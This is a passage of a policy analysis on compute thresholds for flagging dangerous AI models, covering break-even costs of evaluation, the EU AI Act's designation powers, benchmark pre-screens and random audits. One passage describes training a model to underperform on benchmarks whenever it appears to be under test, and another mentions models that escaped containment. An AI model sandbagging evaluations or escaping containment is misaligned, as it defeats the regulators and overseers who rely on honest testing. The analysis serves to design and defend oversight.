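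If AI access doubled the odds, a trial like this would find no significant effect 64% of the time. If access made no difference, the trial would find none about 95% of the time. A null result therefore multiplies the odds of a doubling versus no effect by a likelihood ratio of 64/95, or about two-thirds. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is 27/95, or a little over a quarter.

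Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI access did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing the data, but it is still evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made novices several times better at laboratory work. Anyone basing a classification on that claim would need to address this evidence.

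A classification may depend on something the trial didn't test, such as how much a model helps people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or what models can do with specialised tools. Participants could also switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the results can't rule out danger from any particular model, or from models released since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

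A trial of one model, with the kind of user its classification refers to, would be a fairer check, but it would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

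## How can the ceiling be raised, and at what cost?

The detection ceiling rises only if more of the dangerous models reach the evaluators. Legislators can lower the FLOP cutoff, or they can keep it and also use a criterion other than compute to send some models below it to evaluation. Either change also sends evaluators additional harmless models, which means more tests to pay for and more false alarms.

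### When is one more model worth evaluating?

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, and let Se and Sp be the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity for models of that kind. B is the benefit of detecting a dangerous model, K is the cost of one evaluation, and F is the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless delay. Evaluating the model is worthwhile if

p × Se × B > K + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × F

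The left side is the expected benefit. On the right are the evaluation's cost, which someone pays whatever the result, and the expected cost of a false alarm. The two sides are equal when

p = (K + (1 − Sp) × F) / (Se × B + (1 − Sp) × F)

Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million, a false alarm costs $10 million (both costs are invented), and sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The break-even p is then 3/82, or about 3.7%, if the benefit B is $100 million, and 3/802, or about 0.37%, if B is $1 billion. In the invented example, 5 of the 950 models below the cutoff are dangerous, or about 0.5%, so evaluating a randomly chosen model from this group is worthwhile if B is $1 billion but not if B is $100 million. It becomes worthwhile when B exceeds about $710 million.

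The evaluation may not work as well on small models. The example earlier used an assumed detection rate of only 40% for dangerous models below the cutoff, with false alarms on 42 of the 945 harmless ones (4.4%). At those rates the break-even values are 3.6% and 0.36%, almost the same as before, because fewer false alarms roughly offset the missed detections.

B, the harm that detection prevents, is harder to estimate than the other quantities. It can be much less than the harm the model could do. If detecting the model lowers the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, B is $1 billion, but if it lowers the probability by only a tenth of a point, B is $100 million. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, finding another one may prevent little harm. A cutoff low enough to catch the first few models with a dangerous capability might therefore not be worth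 its cost by the time the hundredth appears.

The chance of danger also varies widely around the 0.5% average. In the version of the example used for audits, 150 of the 950 models are within a factor of ten of the cutoff, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. The chance of danger is 2.7% in this nearer group and 0.125% in the rest. At a benefit of $1 billion, the nearer group is well worth evaluating, but the other 800 models are not. Evaluating all 950 would still yield more than it cost, but only because the gains from the 150 would cover the losses on the 800.

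### Lower, higher or indexed?

Lowering the cutoff tenfold in this version of the example would raise the ceiling from 75% to 95%. The usual argument for lowering it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues accept that argument but note that better defences and the limited number of models regulators can evaluate may be reasons to raise the cutoff instead. They would lower it only as a last resort, because doing so would also capture many older models. A regulator might then need a further condition, such as a development date, to exclude them.

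In 2025 they recommended raising the EU's cutoff to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 captured too many models, including earlier generations that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25, for dates from August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator would need very different cutoffs for 25 models and for 2,007, so the forecasts give little help in choosing one. The EU has kept its cutoff at 10^25.

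The break-even formula also applies to raising the cutoff. In an earlier variant of the invented example, raising it tenfold would leave 30 more models unflagged, of which 6 (20%) are dangerous. That share is far above either break-even value. The change would save $30 million in evaluations and about $48 million in false alarms, but lose 4.8 detections on average. This saves about $16 million per lost detection, so the higher cutoff makes sense only if a detection is worth less than that.

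This calculation assumes that regulators can buy as many evaluations as they want at $1 million each. If skilled evaluators are scarce, lowering the cutoff could reduce the number of dangerous models they detect. Lowering it tenfold would increase the number of flagged models from 50 to 200, and 19 of those 200 would be dangerous. Evaluators detect 12 under the original cutoff. If the same team had to hurry through four times as many models and its sensitivity fell below 12/19, or 63%, it would detect fewer than 12.

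An *indexed* cutoff would move automatically with the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues consider setting it a factor of ten below the largest known run. Epoch AI's figure for that run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would give a cutoff of 5 × 10^25, while David Sacks's figure for leading models would give 10^26. Because the cutoff depends on which runs are known, a leading developer could raise or lower it for everyone by choosing what to disclose, a weakness Erben and colleagues recognise. Indexing also makes planning harder, since training usually takes two to six months and the cutoff could move in the meantime. Nor does it address algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability even as the cutoff rises.

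Regular reviews would let regulators weigh such evidence before moving the cutoff. Erben and colleagues suggest holding them twice a year and publishing projections so that developers can plan. Frontier training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a cutoff meant to flag a steady number of frontier models would have to allow for about a doubling between reviews. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body, which could build up expertise and react faster but would leave developers with less certainty.

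European law allows the cutoff to be raised or lowered. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the cutoff if the aim is to keep catching models with that capability. More efficient hardware makes larger runs affordable, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to follow the frontier. Following the frontier seems closer to the Act's purpose, because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. If the cutoff follows the frontier, a regulator who wants to keep catching models with a fixed capability would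 need another way to do so.

### Joining a second route with "or"

Under a second route, evaluators test a model if it is above the cutoff *or* if the second route selects it. Conditions joined by "and" can only lower the ceiling, whereas conditions joined by "or" can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If r is the share of the dangerous models below the cutoff that the second route selects, then

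ceiling = Se₁ + (1 − Se₁) × r

where Se₁ is the compute screen's sensitivity. Suppose, in the invented example, that a cheap preliminary test, or *pre-screen*, selects 3 of the 5 dangerous models below the cutoff, along with 45 harmless ones. Then r is 60%, and the ceiling rises from 75% to 75% + 25% × 60% = 90%.

If the full evaluation keeps its 80% sensitivity, it detects an average of 14.4 of the 18 dangerous models that now reach it, and overall sensitivity rises from 60% to 72%. It also wrongly marks about 9 of the 45 additional harmless models as dangerous, which raises false alarms from 7 to 16. The PPV therefore falls from 63% to 14.4/30.4, or about 47%. Only about a fifth of the additional positives are dangerous models. If the evaluation detects just 40% of small dangerous models, overall sensitivity rises only to 66%.

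The table compares the pre-screen with two broader remedies, assuming 80% sensitivity and specificity throughout.

| Invented example | Extra full evaluations | Ceiling | Expected overall sensitivity | Expected false alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute screen alone | 0 | 75% | 60% | 7 | 63% |
| Compute screen or pre-screen | 48 | 90% | 72% | 16 | 47% |
| Cutoff ten times lower | 150 | 95% | 76% | 36 | 30% |
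| Every model evaluated | 950 | 100% | 80% | 196 | 8% |

The pre-screen requires 20 extra evaluations for each additional dangerous model found, compared with about 47 for the lower cutoff and 238 for evaluating everything. Of the 48 models it selects, 3 (6.25%) are dangerous. That is above the 3.7% break-even value, so these models are worth evaluating even if a detection is worth only $100 million. At that value, the net gain before paying for the pre-screen would be about $102 million, enough to cover a pre-screen costing up to about $107,000 for each of 950 models.

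A second route's accuracy on all models is a poor guide to how much it adds. For example, a test might flag 16 of the 20 dangerous models, one more than the compute screen does. The ceiling would rise to only 80% if the test flagged the same 15 models and one new one, but to 100% if it flagged all 5 that the screen misses. A less accurate test may therefore be the better choice if it finds dangerous models that the screen misses.

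### The Commission's power to designate models

The EU AI Act already provides a second route. Article 51(1)(b) allows the European Commission to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

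These criteria include things that training compute doesn't measure. A small model with good tools and millions of users could qualify, and a developer can't avoid designation just by cutting training compute by a few percent. The Commission can also update the criteria by delegated act under Article 52(4) of the EU AI Act.

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the cutoff. The designation process is new, and the Commission appointed its scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The members' expertise includes capability evaluation, cyber risk and compute measurement, according to the European Commission's *ai scientific panel* page. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes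 a meeting on 23 November at which members were still working out the scope of their first tasks, and it mentions no alert or designation. Until the Commission uses the power, it is safer to assume that designation adds nothing to the EU's ceiling than to assume it catches every dangerous model it could in principle cover.

Even active use of this power would leave gaps, since it covers only *general-purpose* models. As a guideline, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions, but a narrow biological design tool would probably lack the generality the Act requires, however dangerous it was. The Commission must also compare a model with the most advanced ones. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon but was mediocre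 at everything else might not have "equivalent" capabilities, and the Commission would have to rely on the model's potential impact.

The screen may also miss modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Much less compute can be enough to improve a model greatly, so a company could add a dangerous capability without taking on those duties.

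Designation is also likely to come late. User numbers don't exist until a model is released, and a recital of the EU AI Act acknowledges that people may understand the model's full capabilities better after that. A designated provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and can ask for a reassessment only after six months under Article 52(5). But if the model is available for download, people who already have copies can keep using them.

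The Commission also has to learn that a small model deserves attention. It can require documents from providers and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and their recipients reportedly included developers of the world's most advanced models. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The panel has since contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. This oversight is useful, but it did not include a search for dangerous models below the cutoff.

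Providers of open-source models can be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities unless the model is classified as having systemic risk, so the Commission may lack the records it would want when deciding whether to classify it. But to qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, which lets the AI Office or anyone else test the model without permission.

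### Clauses for models with similar capabilities

A law can also extend its duties automatically to any model as capable as those above the cutoff. Versions of SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill that preceded SB 53, did this. According to Transformer, they covered models above a certain amount of compute, models above a certain cost, and models with capabilities similar to those at the compute cutoff. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as a reasonable way to cope with a fast-moving industry.

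How much such a clause adds depends on which models serve as the reference. If the reference is fixed at the models that 10^26 FLOP could produce when the law passed, the clause offsets algorithmic progress. For example, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the clause would cover a model trained two years later on about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would match the reference. If the reference is instead whatever 10^26 FLOP can currently produce, the clause catches only unusually efficient models, and an ordinary small model could be exempt even if it had a capability that once seemed alarming.

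The clause is partly circular, because a developer may have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A cautious company will test, but a less careful one can avoid testing and later claim that it didn't know. Legislators could reduce this incentive by turning the clause into a benchmark pre-screen, with a specific benchmark and score named in the law, so that ignorance is no defence.

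### Cheap benchmarks before expensive tests

Two studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre describe what such a pre-screen might involve. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, combine a model's scores on several general benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. They weight the scores using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches a threshold based on a reference model that the enforcement authority would choose. They recommend updating the method every six months.

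Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. All general-purpose models would take cheap tests of general ability and efficient tests, possibly using simulated conversations, for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to expensive tests for particular risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, only if it reached a minimum score, showed a warning sign or was intended for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis.

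Vanschoren argues that a model with middling general scores may still be able to help with an attack, but his own first tier could miss such a model. The warning signs he lists concern manipulation and loss of control, so a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking could be exempted before anyone tested its hacking. Adding short hacking and biology tests to the first tier would help. He says cybersecurity benchmarks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

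Another drawback of adding general benchmarks to a compute screen is that the two will often select the same models, because training compute predicts general ability fairly well. The method of Hobbhahn and colleagues should be good at catching a small model that imitates a large one, because that model's general scores will be high for its compute, but the method would be poor at catching a narrow specialist. In the formula, r could be high for the small imitator and near zero for the specialist.

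A developer could also try to avoid scrutiny by training its model to do slightly worse on the chosen benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss measures against this. Keeping some questions secret is one defence, since a developer can't tune a model to fail questions the developer hasn't seen, though it could still train the model to do worse at a whole subject whenever the model appears to be taking a test. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing performance with reported compute and investigating models that do unusually well for their compute. They intend this as a check on whether developers report compute honestly, but it could also serve as a second route to scrutiny. If a model scores far higher than its reported compute would predict, either the report is inaccurate or the model was trained very efficiently, and a regulator has reason to investigate in both cases.

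Cheating on a benchmark does more damage if the benchmark replaces the compute screen than if it is added to it. If a law flags models that meet either the compute threshold or a benchmark pre-screen, a company that defeats the pre-screen only leaves its model where it would have been under the compute screen alone, so the ceiling can't fall below the original 75%. If benchmarks replace the compute screen, every large dangerous model whose score is deliberately kept low reduces the ceiling. Vanschoren's proposed "dual trigger" raises a similar issue, because it would classify models on a "combination" of general capability and harmful tendencies. That should mean either one is enough, since requiring both would exclude dangerous models of only moderate general ability, which he specifically wants to catch.

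Compute can be screened earlier than benchmark performance. Erben and colleagues expect developers to settle their compute allocation three to four weeks before training begins, so a regulator could hear about a large run months before there is a model to test. A benchmark pre-screen has to wait for the model, but it can still finish before release, early enough to keep a downloadable model from spreading, if the law requires developers to run it and wait for the result.

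### Random audits and rules for developers

A random audit is the hardest of these routes to evade, because developers can't influence which models are selected. It is also an expensive way to find dangerous models. In the invented example, auditing 100 of the 950 models below the cutoff would cost $100 million and produce about 20 false alarms. The audited group would include about 0.5 dangerous models on average, which would raise the ceiling to only about 78%. The pre-screen raises it to 90% with half as many full evaluations. Audits are worth their cost mainly as a measuring tool, and perhaps as a deterrent, since a company that kept a run just below the cutoff would still face about a 10% chance of an evaluation. Audits would also include some models that had cheated on the pre-screen.

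Legislators could instead attach the duty to the developer. For instance, any company that had trained a model above the cutoff would have to evaluate all its new models for dangerous capabilities, whatever their size. The revenue conditions in the American state laws, by contrast, narrow the set of covered models because they apply in addition to the compute cutoff. Suppose, in the invented example, that 2 of the 5 missed dangerous models and 60 harmless models below the cutoff come from companies that also have a model above it. The ceiling rises to 85% and overall sensitivity to 68%. About 3.2% of the added models are dangerous, so evaluating them is worthwhile if a detection is worth $1 billion, but falls just short of being worthwhile if a detection is worth $100 million.

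Such a rule would cover a small model that a leading company distils from its large one, or a model like GPT-5, for which OpenAI used less compute than outsiders expected. It could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which outside testers never see. A regulator would know which companies the rule covered before they trained their next model. Companies could respond by moving small projects into subsidiaries, so the law would have to count affiliates, as California's act already does for revenue.

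The rule would miss developers that never train anything large. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model and a university laboratory with a biological tool would both be exempt. DeepSeek might also be exempt under the American states' cutoff, if V4-Pro is typical of its largest models. The regulator also has to know who has trained a large model. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a database of large computing clusters and their owners, and requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent a great deal of computing power. They note that the AI Act doesn't clearly give regulators the authority to impose the cloud requirement, and that many such checks would need international cooperation.

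### Why not evaluate every model?

Evaluating every model would remove the ceiling. Transformer objects that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that the expense would put many start-ups out of business while the largest companies could easily afford it. It also expects only a marginal reduction in risk.

In the invented example, evaluating the other 950 models would find 4 more dangerous ones, at a cost of $950 million for the evaluations and $1.89 billion for the 189 additional false alarms. Evaluation would also add proportionally more to the cost of smaller training runs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a $1 million evaluation would add about a seventh. The computing for a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so the same evaluation would cost about 14 times as much as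 the training.

Transformer is too quick to treat the gain as marginal, though. Evaluating every model in the example would raise the share of dangerous ones found from 60% to 80%, and whether that is worth $2.84 billion depends on how much harm each detection prevents. Transformer's argument is much stronger against testing everything than against a targeted second route, and Transformer itself accepts a similar-capabilities clause. If a pre-screen cost $10,000 per model, running it on all 950 would cost $9.5 million, about a hundredth of the price of evaluating them all. For the developer of a model trained with a 10^23 run, the $10,000 would still equal a seventh of the run's computing cost. Vanschoren recommends shared testing infrastructure and free, open-source benchmarks, which would move part of that cost from small developers to the public.
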